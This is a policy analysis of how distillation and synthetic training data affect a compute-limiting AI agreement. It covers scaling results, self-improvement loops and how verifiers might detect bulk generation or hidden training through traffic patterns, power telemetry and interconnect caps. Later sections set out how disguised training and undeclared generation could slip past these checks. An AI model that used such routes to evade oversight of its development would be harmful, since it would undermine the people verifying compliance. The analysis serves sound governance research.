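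### Rewritten web text

Rewriting affects the first and longest stage of training, where the student learns general knowledge and language. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, studied how much of a fixed compute budget a developer should spend on it. For a student with N parameters that trains on D tokens, of which a fraction R are rewrites by a model with Nᵣ parameters, they count:

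Total FLOP ≈ 6ND + 4NᵣRD

The 4Nᵣ covers both reading the original page and writing the new one.

The team used FinePhrase, with its 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter. For general web text, the best share of rewrites rose with the compute budget, from under 10 per cent at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32 per cent at 10²² FLOP. This is because a larger student uses more compute per training token, while the rewriter uses the same amount. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports the same trend for another method, in which making the data took 26.7 per cent of all compute for a 400-million-parameter student and 19.2 per cent for a 1.1-billion-parameter one.

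The largest student in Roberts and colleagues' study had 22 billion parameters and a compute budget of 10²² FLOP. By their formula, it trained on about 75 billion tokens, and producing the rewritten third of those tokens took about 1.6 per cent of the compute. The student scored 0.983 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error, against 1.061 for the same model trained only on the original pages. The rewriter, trained with about eleven times as much compute as the student, scored 0.972.

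The student improved much more on mathematics and code. Training only on rewrites cut the error on mathematics from 1.33 to 0.80 and on code from 1.04 to 0.53. Roberts and colleagues point out that the rewriter had itself trained on better mathematics and code than the web pages contained, so the student was apparently learning some of that material through the rewrites. Their figures apply to one collection of web pages, and rewriting helped less in a test on another.

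### Capability against compute

The table lists these results alongside estimates of the compute behind them. The lower figure for DeepSeek's corpus covers only the text DeepSeek kept. The upper figure assumes that DeepSeek's 5,000 chip-hours produced 2,000 tokens per chip per second, the worst-case speed from Cankaya and colleagues, and that DeepSeek discarded most of the output. Google hasn't published the size of s1's teacher, so the s1 row assumes a teacher of R1's size and traces of R1's average length. It counts all 59,029 traces. The Bespoke-32B row also assumes traces of R1's average length.

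| Student | Generated text it trained on | Generation FLOP | Training FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, 32B (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 1,000 traces | About 2 × 10¹⁹ | Under 3 × 10¹⁹ | AIME 26.7 → 50.0 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 traces | At least 7 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁹ per pass | AIME 63.3 |
| R1 student, 1.5B (*DeepSeek-R1*) | 4.3 billion tokens | 3 × 10²⁰ to 3 × 10²¹ | About 10²⁰ | AIME 28.9 |
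| R1 student, 7B | Same corpus | Same | 4–5 × 10²⁰ | AIME 55.5 |
| R1 student, 32B | Same corpus | Same | 1.7–2.5 × 10²¹ | AIME 72.6 |
| R1 student, 70B | Same corpus | Same | 3.6–5.4 × 10²¹ | AIME 70.0 |
| Web-text student, 22B, one third rewrites (Roberts and colleagues) | 24 billion tokens | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 10²² | Error on web text 1.061 → 0.983 |
| Web-text student, 22B, all rewrites | 75 billion tokens | 5 × 10²⁰ | 10²² | Error on mathematics 1.33 → 0.80 |

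The first few thousand traces give a student model most of its gain in capability, and later ones add much less, so the gain per unit of generation compute is not fixed. Bespoke-32B and DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student were both trained on R1's outputs. DeepSeek's model had 47 times as many examples but scored only 9.3 points higher.

A developer also generates a corpus only once and can train several students on it. DeepSeek trained six students on its corpus. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), a study of the energy that distillation uses, ran each teacher once per dataset and reused the text for students of every size.

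### What limits the gain

Student size is the clearest limit. Trained on the same corpus, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9 on AIME and its 14-billion-parameter student scored 69.7. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) similarly found that synthetic pretraining text improved a 1.5-billion-parameter student more than a 300-million-parameter one. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites Huang and colleagues, who found that models below a critical size can't learn rare, complex tasks even from unlimited data, because common tasks use up their capacity.

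A better teacher doesn't remove this limit. *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired five sizes of student with five sizes of teacher, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on school and competition mathematics, with the teacher in the training loop rather than from a stored file of its outputs. Students gained from larger teachers only until the teacher was about their own size. The smallest student scored 40.8 per cent with a 3-billion-parameter teacher but only 37.7 per cent with a 14-billion-parameter one. *MI-Distillation* (2026) notes a similar problem with stored traces, where the detail that makes a strong teacher's reasoning informative can also make it too hard for a small student to follow.

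The training data also has to cover the skill the student is meant to learn. Nearly half of DeepSeek's examples were mathematics and about a quarter were code, but only 1.3 per cent were classed as science and technology. That may explain why the 32-billion-parameter student came much closer to R1 in mathematics than in science. A student trained on a narrow corpus can look very strong on one test and still be a weak model overall. The 1.5-billion-parameter student beat GPT-4o on AIME by 28.9 to 9.3 but lost to it on the science questions by 33.8 to 49.9.

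Generating more text doesn't necessarily widen its coverage. A corpus can be enlarged by sampling more answers to the same questions from the same teacher, or by adding new questions or source documents. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) separates these two methods, which most studies have mixed. Returns diminish even with many source documents. Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which a 123-billion-parameter model wrote mathematical text from web pages, and students stopped improving at around 300 billion tokens. Generating that many tokens would take about 7 × 10²² FLOP.

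The small reasoning datasets work partly because the student can already do most of what they show. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their starting model was pretrained on a great deal of reasoning, and that the 1,000 traces merely activated the ability. Only 53.6 per cent of those traces reached the right answer, which supports this explanation, since a student learning new mathematics from them would have learned many mistakes. *LIMO* argues similarly that the model must already have the knowledge and that the examples must show how to use it.

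If that explanation is right, a developer can get this kind of gain only once. A thousand examples greatly improve a model that has never learned to reason at length, but a model that already does so has much less left to activate. Leading models have had extensive reasoning training since 2025, so a company would be wrong to expect another twenty-point jump from a thousand of its own model's traces.

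Finally, a student can become more like its teacher without becoming more able. During training, Bao and colleagues tracked the probability the teacher assigned to the student's text and the number of held-out problems the student solved. Both rose at first. In the runs where accuracy later fell, the probability kept rising, so the student's writing was becoming more like the teacher's while it solved fewer problems. An inspector or buyer who judged a student by how closely its text resembled the teacher's would overrate its ability.

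### What distillation does to an agreement

Training on a teacher's outputs mainly moves existing capability into smaller training runs. All six of DeepSeek's students took less than 10²² FLOP to train, so under the MIRI draft anyone could repeat those runs without reporting them. Counting the compute used to generate the data wouldn't change this, because even with the upper estimate for generation, the 70-billion-parameter student comes to about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. The European method of counting makes a difference for corpora of hundreds of billions of tokens, but training on a few billion tokens of good reasoning traces falls below the reporting threshold either way.

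A rule that allowed only weak teachers would restrict reasoning traces much more than rewritten text. The difference between Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B suggests that a student of reasoning benefits from the best teacher it can follow. Rewriting needs a much less capable model. Roberts and colleagues cite a finding by Maini and colleagues that rewriters larger than about 3 billion parameters brought little further benefit. The 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter that Roberts and colleagues used took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so even Miotti's proposed ban on all models above 10²⁴ FLOP would leave it available.

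Producing the text is also getting cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the price of running a standard set of AI tests at a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 73 per year, and concludes that the cost of good reasoning traces is falling rapidly. Part of the drop comes from smaller models and more efficient methods, which use less compute, though prices can also fall for other reasons. A fixed stock of chips could therefore produce more good training text each year.

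Smaller models are harder to monitor once trained. DeepSeek's instructions for running R1 call for 16 chips, which is also the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. The weights of the 32-billion-parameter student take up about 64 gigabytes at the usual precision and fit on one of these chips. The owner of an unmonitored 16-chip cluster could therefore run either one copy of R1 or sixteen copies of the student, which is nearly as good at competition mathematics.

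Distillation also makes it less useful to keep a strong model's weights secret. Muennighoff and colleagues collected their traces through Google's public interface, without access to the weights, and trained a student that scored within about three points of the Gemini model on AIME. A lagging company or country with ordinary customer access could do the same with current models, though its copy would be strong mainly in the subjects it had asked about.

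None of these students had to outperform its teacher to be useful to its owner. An agreement meant only to stop anyone from going beyond today's best models can tolerate students catching up to their teachers. If the agreement is also meant to keep the most dangerous existing abilities with a few monitored operators, it has to restrict who can obtain large numbers of outputs from models with those abilities, because training a student on the outputs takes too little compute to exceed the agreement's limits.

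## Whether generated data can carry models past their teachers

No student in those recipes clearly beat the model it learned from. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives a reason why later students might. A model that uses more computation on a question usually gives a better answer, so a student can learn from better answers than its teacher ordinarily gives. If the student then uses more computation too, its answers may be better still, and a third model can learn from those.

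### Amplify, distil, repeat

An earlier version of Ord's essay, which Forethought published in February 2025, explains the cycle through AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Erben and colleagues used to test their counting rule. For a given board position, the program's neural network estimates how likely a skilled player is to choose each move and how likely the player whose turn it is will win. On its own, the network plays by something like intuition.

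During training, two copies of the network played 25,000 games against each other. Before each move, a search program explored possible moves and replies, calling the network thousands of times to decide which lines to explore further. The search found better moves than the network did on its own, but required much more computation. The developers then trained the network to predict the moves the search favoured and the eventual winner of each game. Without searching, the improved network could produce moves close to those that had previously required a search. It then guided a stronger search, and the cycle repeated.

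Ord calls the search step amplification, the training step distillation, and the whole process iterated distillation and amplification. Anthony and colleagues discovered it independently in 2017 and called it expert iteration. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a slow "expert" that improves decisions one position at a time and a fast "apprentice" that learns to apply those improvements to positions it hasn't seen.

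AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, after 36 hours. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, when the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search. With search, its Elo rating was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the final network rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

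An agreement that permits inference already lets people run today's models on a problem for as long as they like. A student that only learns to give quickly the answers its teacher reaches after long thinking therefore makes an existing capability cheaper. It passes the frontier only if, when it thinks for a long time itself, it reaches answers that its teacher couldn't have found with any affordable amount of thinking. AlphaGo Zero did this, but Go suits the method unusually well because the rules determine who won, the program can produce new positions without end, and search dependably improves play.

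### Finding rare successes

The simplest form of amplification with language models is to try many times. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a hundred attempts, it has a 99 per cent chance of at least one success in 500 attempts, and an automatic check can identify the correct answer. Suppose the next model trains on such successes and learns to solve the problem half the time. Harder problems that took the old model ten thousand attempts may then take the new one a few hundred. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes more elaborate searches, which explore partial lines of reasoning, and notes that developers can train the results back into the model's weights.

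According to Ord, reports suggest that OpenAI trained its o3 model on many runs of the earlier o1. That would be one turn of this cycle at a leading company.

A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules, which makes it as strict a test as the rules of Go. The machine-checked proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are therefore unusually good training material. No human wrote them, some settle previously open questions, and a student model can't learn a false step from them. But a single proof may teach the student little beyond one result, so the gain depends on how many such proofs a developer can produce and how widely their methods apply.

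### Experiments with repeated rounds

Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, ran the cycle with no stronger model and no human answers. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote short Lua programs and predicted each one's output four times. An interpreter then ran each program to get the true output. Programs whose output the model mispredicted at least once went into a training pool, which grew from 300 to 900 to 2,100 programs over three rounds. After each round, Schröder trained a fresh copy of the original model on the whole pool, and the trained model wrote the next batch of programs.

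On a new test of 2,340 programs, accuracy rose from 8.3 per cent to 8.7, 13.8 and then 16.7 per cent. The interpreter gives the right answer even when all of the model's attempts fail, so the model could learn from problems it had never solved. Filtering its own attempts would not have allowed this.

Schröder also had the original model write all 2,100 programs and trained it on them once. It scored 14.6 per cent, and the 2.1-point difference from the result with repeated rounds was too small to be conclusive. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the amount of checked data rather than the repeated rounds. This would be a problem for an agreement, because a company could leave its permitted model unchanged for years while it wrote checked problems, then train only once at the end. But the same loop brought no gain on tasks in real code repositories or for an agent with 27 billion parameters.

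*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) also removed the outside check. Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, wrote its own questions and solutions from topic names alone. It kept a question if it reached the same answer in a fresh attempt and again after rewording the question, but dropped questions the student already answered reliably. A slowly updated copy of the model, which could see the solution, then guided the student's reasoning.

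On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model's score without written reasoning rose from 37.5 to 43.1 per cent after three rounds and 47.7 after seven, then was 46.2 after both twelve and twenty. With written reasoning, the original model already scored 69.9, and training raised this only to 71.1. So most of the gain without written reasoning was ability the model already showed when it wrote out its reasoning. Scores on school mathematics problems improved more, from 72.7 to 80.9 with written reasoning. Sick and colleagues conclude that their method "can only amplify existing knowledge".

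Other experiments level off at a similar point:

- *FormulaSPIN* (2026), on writing spreadsheet formulas, reports a rise from 63.4 to 69.1 per cent over four rounds and then almost no change.
- *Better, Faster* (2026) extended two standard methods of training on a model's own correct answers to five rounds of medical questions. Scores rose and then fell, perhaps because easy problems came to dominate the data. A method that sought out harder problems kept improving, but by less each time.
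- *Reflective Recovery* (2026) reports that adding a second round of data, drawn from problems the model had failed in the first, raised scores on two years of the AIME competition by 7.1 and 10.0 points. That held with 10,000 training examples, while the results with 8,000 were mixed.

Most of these models are very small, so the experiments may understate what the cycle can do. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters gained almost nothing from training on its own answers to logic puzzles, while one with 12 billion came close to a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family that had not been trained this way. A model apparently has to be right fairly often before it can learn much from its own judgement. None of the experiments shows improvement as sustained as AlphaGo Zero's, but they do show students outperforming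 the models that wrote their data.

### When the check is weak

Without any check on the generated data, models can get worse with each generation. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline in performance when successive generations of models train on more and more generated data. Rare facts and unusual phrasings disappear first, because a model produces them less often than they occur in its training data, so the next model sees even fewer of them.

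*Context Collapse* (2026), a survey, cites a theoretical result that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can halt improvement, as well as critics who think many catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training setups. The critics have a good case where an agreement is concerned, because companies would still have their old human-written data to mix in, and Roberts and colleagues' student models improved when rewrites made up a third, or even all, of their training text.

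Checking generated answers can help a student model outperform its teacher. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) describes a small model that learned arithmetic from another model's answers. Trained on 10 million unchecked answers, fifty times as many examples as the teacher had trained on, the student was still worse than the teacher. A perfect checker nearly doubled the student's accuracy. The student overtook its teacher when the checker scored about 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 meant choosing at random and 1 meant never making a mistake.

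However, an imperfect checker does worst on problems the model rarely solves, which are the ones that matter most. Suppose it accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in a hundred. If the model solves a problem half the time, about 99 per cent of the accepted answers are right. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, only about half are right. If it succeeds once in ten thousand, about 99 per cent are wrong. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that the samples can include a correct answer that the available check cannot identify.

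This is why the cycle looks strongest in mathematics and programming. In other fields, the judging model's preferences shape every later generation. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) finds that a checker with a narrow view of the data removes the variety that repeated training needs. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) proves, for a simple statistical model, that a biased checker can still bring short-term improvement, depending on how biased and how selective it is and how much data it passes.

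### What reinforcement learning costs

Reinforcement learning offers the clearest evidence that models can improve on their own attempts at a large scale. OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 show accuracy on AIME problems rising from about 26 to 88 per cent as compute for reinforcement learning grew 10,000-fold. Ord concludes from the same charts that reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude of extra compute as longer thinking does for a similar gain, since letting a model think 100 times longer typically raises its score from about 20 to 80 per cent.

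One cause is that reinforcement learning extracts very little information from each attempt, often a single score for thousands of tokens. Another finding is that much of the early benefit came from models learning to use longer reasoning, and less from better answers of the same length. This matters for distillation because a successor that has to reason just as long hasn't absorbed the amplified model's advantage the way AlphaGo Zero's network did.

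Ord wrote in October 2025 that the gains available from this source for little compute were nearly exhausted. Models have improved rapidly since, so the estimate is a poor guide to overall progress, but the compute requirement it describes would matter a great deal under a cap. Ord puts the compute for Grok 4's post-training at about 10²⁶ FLOP. The MIRI draft's limit for further training is 10²³ FLOP, so a legal run would add about 0.1% to the post-training compute that model has already received. A developer could do more by generating the attempts as permitted inference and training only on the successes.

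### How much thinking replaces training

Ruiloba Portilla tested both halves of Ord's argument against public benchmark results in August 2026. The first is that a model below a training threshold could match one above it by using more inference. Under Ord's rule of thumb, each additional order of magnitude of inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training, so a 10²⁴ FLOP model with 10,000 times the inference would perform roughly like a 10²⁷ FLOP model.

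Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results by the number of tokens each model used and by its estimated training compute, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. To reach 70 per cent on the GPQA Diamond science questions, models in one group needed 1.6 million tokens, while models with ten times the training compute needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that one order of magnitude of training compute is worth about 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference, a factor of 25. The inverse of that rate is about 0.7, which agrees with Ord's figure. However, the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

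Using more tokens at inference can make up for less training compute only up to a point. Scores flattened beyond a certain number of tokens in every half-year that Ruiloba Portilla examined, and models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. The gain per extra token also varied by task. OpenAI released two models together, the larger trained with nine times as much compute as the smaller. The larger gained about five times as much per extra token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller gained more on a test of tool use. Over time, scores at a given token budget rose, and on some tests models could use more tokens before their scores levelled off, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend. Longer thinking therefore makes a training-compute threshold less effective, but the threshold is still useful.

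The evidence on the second half, the repeated cycle, is more circumstantial. Developers have been making models smaller, relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, by a factor of about 0.58 a year. Smaller models generate text more cheaply, which suits a company producing large amounts of training data, but also one with many customers. The cost of a given level of performance has also fallen steeply. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the preconditions for the cycle are in place, but that public data can't show whether any company is running it.

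These estimates are based on little data, and much of the training compute is estimated too. The analysis also measures single runs with larger token budgets and leaves out repeated sampling and filtering, which DeepSeek used to make its corpus. It may therefore understate how much better a model's selected answers can be than its usual ones.

By a rough calculation, one turn of the cycle might take about 10²² FLOP. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters answers 800,000 questions, about as many as in DeepSeek's corpus, and spends 50,000 tokens on each instead of its usual 2,000. By the rules of thumb, generation takes 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, and perhaps half as much again because the texts are so long. Training the same model once on answers shortened to 2,000 tokens takes about 10²¹. The training alone is a tenth of what the MIRI draft lets a developer do without reporting it, and adding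 the generation brings the total to roughly the reporting threshold. Compute would hardly prevent anyone from trying. It is far less certain how much of the advantage of 25 times more thinking would remain after the answers are shortened.

### How fast the data is getting cheaper

Ruiloba Portilla's estimate that costs fall 73-fold a year looks inconsistent with Epoch AI's newer estimate of 13-fold (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Roodman and Bye measured the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, whereas Ruiloba Portilla multiplied token prices by the number of tokens needed to run a broad index of AI tests.

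The choice of tests accounts for some of the difference, since Roodman and Bye found prices falling 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold in games. Timing probably accounts for more. The price of a given score falls at 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, and at 4.7-fold a year two years later. Ruiloba Portilla's figure is close to the early rate, as one would expect if the index mostly captures recently reached levels of performance. The figure is also sensitive to single models. A weighted average gives 32,000-fold when it includes the performance level at which the expensive o1 distorts the trend, and 27-fold when it excludes that level.

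*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) derives much smaller figures from companies' posted prices. Adjusted for model quality, those prices fell by 0.73 log points, or roughly half, each year.

| What the estimate follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|
| Cost of running an index of tests at a given score, median (Ruiloba Portilla) | 73-fold |
| Cost of a given score when a model first reaches it (Roodman and Bye) | 75-fold |
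| Cost of a given score, average | 13-fold |
| Cost of a given score two years later | 4.7-fold |
| Posted price, adjusted for quality (Zhu) | About 2-fold |
| Posted price of the same model | About 1.1-fold |

The last row may be the most relevant to an agreement that freezes the strongest models. The cost of reaching a given score falls quickly, largely because developers keep releasing models that do the same work with less computation. If they had to keep generating data with the same model, its price might fall by only about a tenth each year. Developers could still train small models within the limits, so some of the faster decline would continue for easier material.

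Falling token prices may not make data for the hardest problems cheaper. Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use rose faster than token prices fell.

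## Telling bulk generation from customer serving

A developer has to run a model millions of times to produce that much data, with nobody waiting for the answers. This changes how the operator uses its chips, so a verifier could try to detect this work from its traffic, its power draw or its share of the company's total model output.

### What a bulk job looks like

One difference is how many requests a chip handles at once. To generate a token, the chip reads the model's weights from memory, and one reading serves every request in the current batch. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second. Each weight takes up two bytes and needs two operations per request, so the chip has to process roughly 300 requests together before its speed is limited by arithmetic rather than memory. (Each request's stored context also uses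 memory, so batches of long requests are smaller.) A chat service often can't hold requests until it has 300, because people expect a reply to start within a second or two, but a bulk job can fill every batch.

The owner of a bulk job can wait overnight for any particular answer, so the job can load the chips evenly around the clock or mostly while customers are asleep, whereas chat traffic rises and falls with the day.

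Bulk generation and customer serving can differ greatly in their ratio of input to output tokens. A mathematics corpus might consist of 100-token problems and 10,000-token solutions, so 99 per cent of the tokens are output. In customer traffic, input increasingly outweighs output. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens that passed through the company's service, which connects customers to models from dozens of developers. In October 2026, input made up 99 per cent of the tokens used by AI agents, because an agent typically sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step.

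The prompts in a bulk job also tend to repeat the same instructions. FinePhrase, for example, was made by applying a few instructions to a very large number of web pages. One account or a few may send all the prompts, and the outputs go to a disk the developer controls instead of to thousands of separate customers.

### Ordinary work with the same traits

Ordinary commercial batch jobs also have most of these traits. By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were selling batch services at about half price to customers who could wait up to 24 hours. A retailer might use one to translate a million product descriptions. That job comes from one account, repeats one instruction, fills its batches and can run at night. The discount makes commercial sense because it lets the provider use chips that would otherwise be idle.

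Agents have made steady, machine-paced traffic normal too, because they can keep sending requests for hours unattended. OpenRouter scores each API key (the code that identifies a customer's software) on seven signals, including how often it uses tools and how quickly one request follows another. Keys classed as agents sent 19 per cent of tokens in December 2025 and 79 per cent in November 2026. In October, their conversations averaged 112 turns, compared with 6 for keys classed as human. The median gap between their requests was 8.5 seconds, compared with 47 seconds for human keys.

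Very heavy use by one account is also less suspicious than it used to be. The average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as the average human request. Much of that text was repeated, and providers try to cache it so that the model doesn't have to process it again. A verifier who treated repeated prompts or large volumes as signs of a training corpus would flag many programmers. OpenRouter cautions that its labels describe how a key behaves, not who or what is behind it. Any classifier of bulk jobs would have the same limitation, since it would recognise the pattern of use but not the purpose.

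The destination of outputs is a poor clue to whether a company is generating training data, because outputs from its own programming, research and testing also stay on its disks. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, note that a significant amount of chip use goes to experiments rather than final training runs. A safety team that generates a million answers to the same set of test questions, for example, is running a bulk job by any technical measure.

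The ratio of input to output is probably the most useful of these traits, because few ordinary jobs turn very short prompts into very long answers. One that does is solving hard mathematical problems for a customer. Many training corpora also lack this ratio. When a model rewrites a web page, the input is about as long as the output, and a corpus of agent records has the same ratio as ordinary agent traffic because the work is of the same kind.

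A verifier could combine the traits, but would still face a great many false alarms. Suppose that one large job in a thousand is making a training corpus, and that a test flags 90 per cent of such jobs and 5 per cent of all others. Among 1,000 jobs, it would flag about 50 innocent ones and probably the one corpus. The verifier would then have to ask what each job was for, and the operator could give the same answer for all of them. (Providers do search for suspicious accounts among their customers, but in that case the provider wants to find them. Here the provider may be the one making the corpus.)

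### What power readings can detect

With physical measurements, a verifier doesn't have to rely on the operator's description of its traffic. Several teams tested such measurements in 2026, with good results for detecting training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings from the chip's own sensors, such as power. The other teams measured current or power outside the chip.

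| Study | What it measured | Detection | Training deliberately disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Over 100 hours of on-chip readings, nine chip types | 98% accuracy | 43% detected in the hardest case |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of supply current, one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected in the hardest case, at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of supply current, one H200 | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | Included in the figure to the left |
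| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole data centre | At least 96% of training runs, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs caught within a day, with 0.1% false alarms |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the tests and the disguises differed. In particular, Kimpson didn't test the disguise that caused the most trouble in the two earlier studies.

On a single chip, the clearest sign of training is the optimizer update, which changes the model's weights. Gargiulo and Kulp explain that memory speed probably limits this phase, so the chip briefly draws less power, a pattern that inference lacks. They recorded seventeen open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and twenty-five kinds of non-AI work, and tested their classifier on models that weren't in its training data. Disguising the training slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent.

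The chips in a large training run all calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, which creates a rhythm in the whole building's power use. Kimpson and colleagues tracked this rhythm as it drifted, using a method borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave research. In their simulations, a meter that took two readings a second was enough. The disguise that best survived a day of monitoring needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result in a small training experiment. The main weakness is that nobody has yet checked the method against a real data centre.

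The Kimpson monitor had been given no examples of training, yet it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training during a separate day of testing, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. It wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of the five-second windows in which the model was generating tokens and 0.1 per cent of idle windows. The experiment used a model with only 168 million parameters, and the method is reliable only if the verifier has a complete and honest recording of the declared work.

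These results are impressive for enforcing a rule against hidden training, but an undisguised data-generation job passes all of these tests. The Gargiulo and Kulp classifier was even trained on inference examples that resemble bulk generation, because each workload ran continuously in a loop.

The Kimpson design might in principle tell bulk generation from customer serving, since an alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. When the reference recordings left out prompt reading, the monitor flagged all of it, even though it is an ordinary part of inference. A verifier could perhaps use only interactive chat as the reference, so that a job with a very different balance of reading and writing would set off the alarm. Nobody has tested this, and the operator could reasonably insist that the reference include its batch service. The monitor would then accept the generation of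 a training corpus as well as ordinary batch jobs such as writing product descriptions.

Bulk generation may also cause the opposite error, where inference looks like training on a data-centre meter. Kimpson and colleagues warn that offline batch inference, such as large-scale model evaluation, may have a training-like rhythm, so a job that generates a training corpus could trigger an investigation. Under a rule that restricts only training, inspectors would have to clear the operator once they found that the weights hadn't changed.

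### Power as a limit on hidden work

An operator might leave a data-generation job out of its declaration altogether. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* calculates an upper bound on how much undeclared work of any kind a power meter could miss. Hidden work needs energy that the verifier could mistake for the energy of declared work, and chip time that the declared work leaves free. Whichever of these allows less hidden work sets the bound.

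The energy allowance is generous because operations don't all use the same amount of energy. On an Nvidia A100 chip, an operation in one common number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. The same electricity use can therefore correspond to quite different amounts of computation. In the worst case, power readings alone couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 1 because the chip works faster in some number formats than in others. This is a conservative upper bound that real schedules may never reach, but the researchers constructed one that hid work equal to 0.41 times that capacity.

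With much more information, including reruns of the declared work, the bound fell to 0.059. That is a large improvement and would make a big hidden training run slow, but it would still leave enough capacity to generate a training corpus. The two trillion tokens in the earlier worked example took 2 × 10²³ FLOP to generate. At their peak rate of 312 trillion operations a second, 1,000 A100s could do that in about four months using 5.9 per cent of their capacity. Generation would take longer in practice because chips seldom reach their peak rate while generating text, but an agreement might last for many years.

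### Limits on links between chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested whether slow cables between groups of chips could block large training runs, using two machines with two A100s each. The machines exchanged an average of 1 to 3 gigabytes a second during training and about 10 kilobytes a second during text inference, roughly a hundred thousand times less. Image generation came closest to the proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second, peaking at about 700 kilobytes. An alarm based on this limit also caught a training method designed to communicate less.

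The difference arises because copies of a model must share weight corrections during training. For DeepSeek-R1, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that this takes about 1.3 terabytes per step in each direction, or roughly 100 gigabytes a second. Copies that only answer requests don't need to communicate with one another. At two bytes per token, a group of 72 chips generating 10,000 tokens per chip per second sends out about 1.4 megabytes a second.

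A training corpus is just as compact. At two bytes per token, two trillion tokens take up 4 terabytes. A link capped at 1 megabyte a second could carry that in about 46 days, and ten such links could carry it in less than five. A cap low enough to make this difficult would also block customers' answers.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that the method can't distinguish inference on one model from inference on another. It is even less likely to separate two jobs that run the same model. They also warn that link limits may not work well against reinforcement learning, because so much of it is inference. That is a serious weakness for an agreement on training, apart from the problem of stored data. Their prototype also measured traffic with software on the operator's machines, so a dishonest operator could easily falsify the readings.

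### Two trillion tokens beside ordinary traffic

A verifier who can't tell bulk generation from customer serving by the type of work might still notice an unusual amount of it, depending on how much the company's models normally process.

Google reported 480 trillion tokens a month in May 2025. The total had passed 1.3 quadrillion by that October, according to The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, and 3.2 quadrillion by May 2026, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. More recent figures cover only the service through which other companies' software uses Google's models. That service handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, according to Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026)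 reports that China as a whole used over 500 trillion tokens a day in June.

The table converts these figures to 30-day months where necessary and compares them with a corpus of two trillion tokens.

| Traffic | Tokens per month | Two trillion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Google, May 2025 | 480 trillion | 0.4% |
| Google, October 2025 (The Decoder) | 1.3 quadrillion | 0.15% |
| Google, May 2026 (PC Gamer) | 3.2 quadrillion | 0.06% |
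| Google's service for developers, October 2026 (Rijo) | About 1.4 quadrillion | 0.14% |
| OpenRouter, late November 2026 | About 1.1 quadrillion | 0.19% |
| All of China, June 2026 (TechNode) | About 15 quadrillion | 0.01% |

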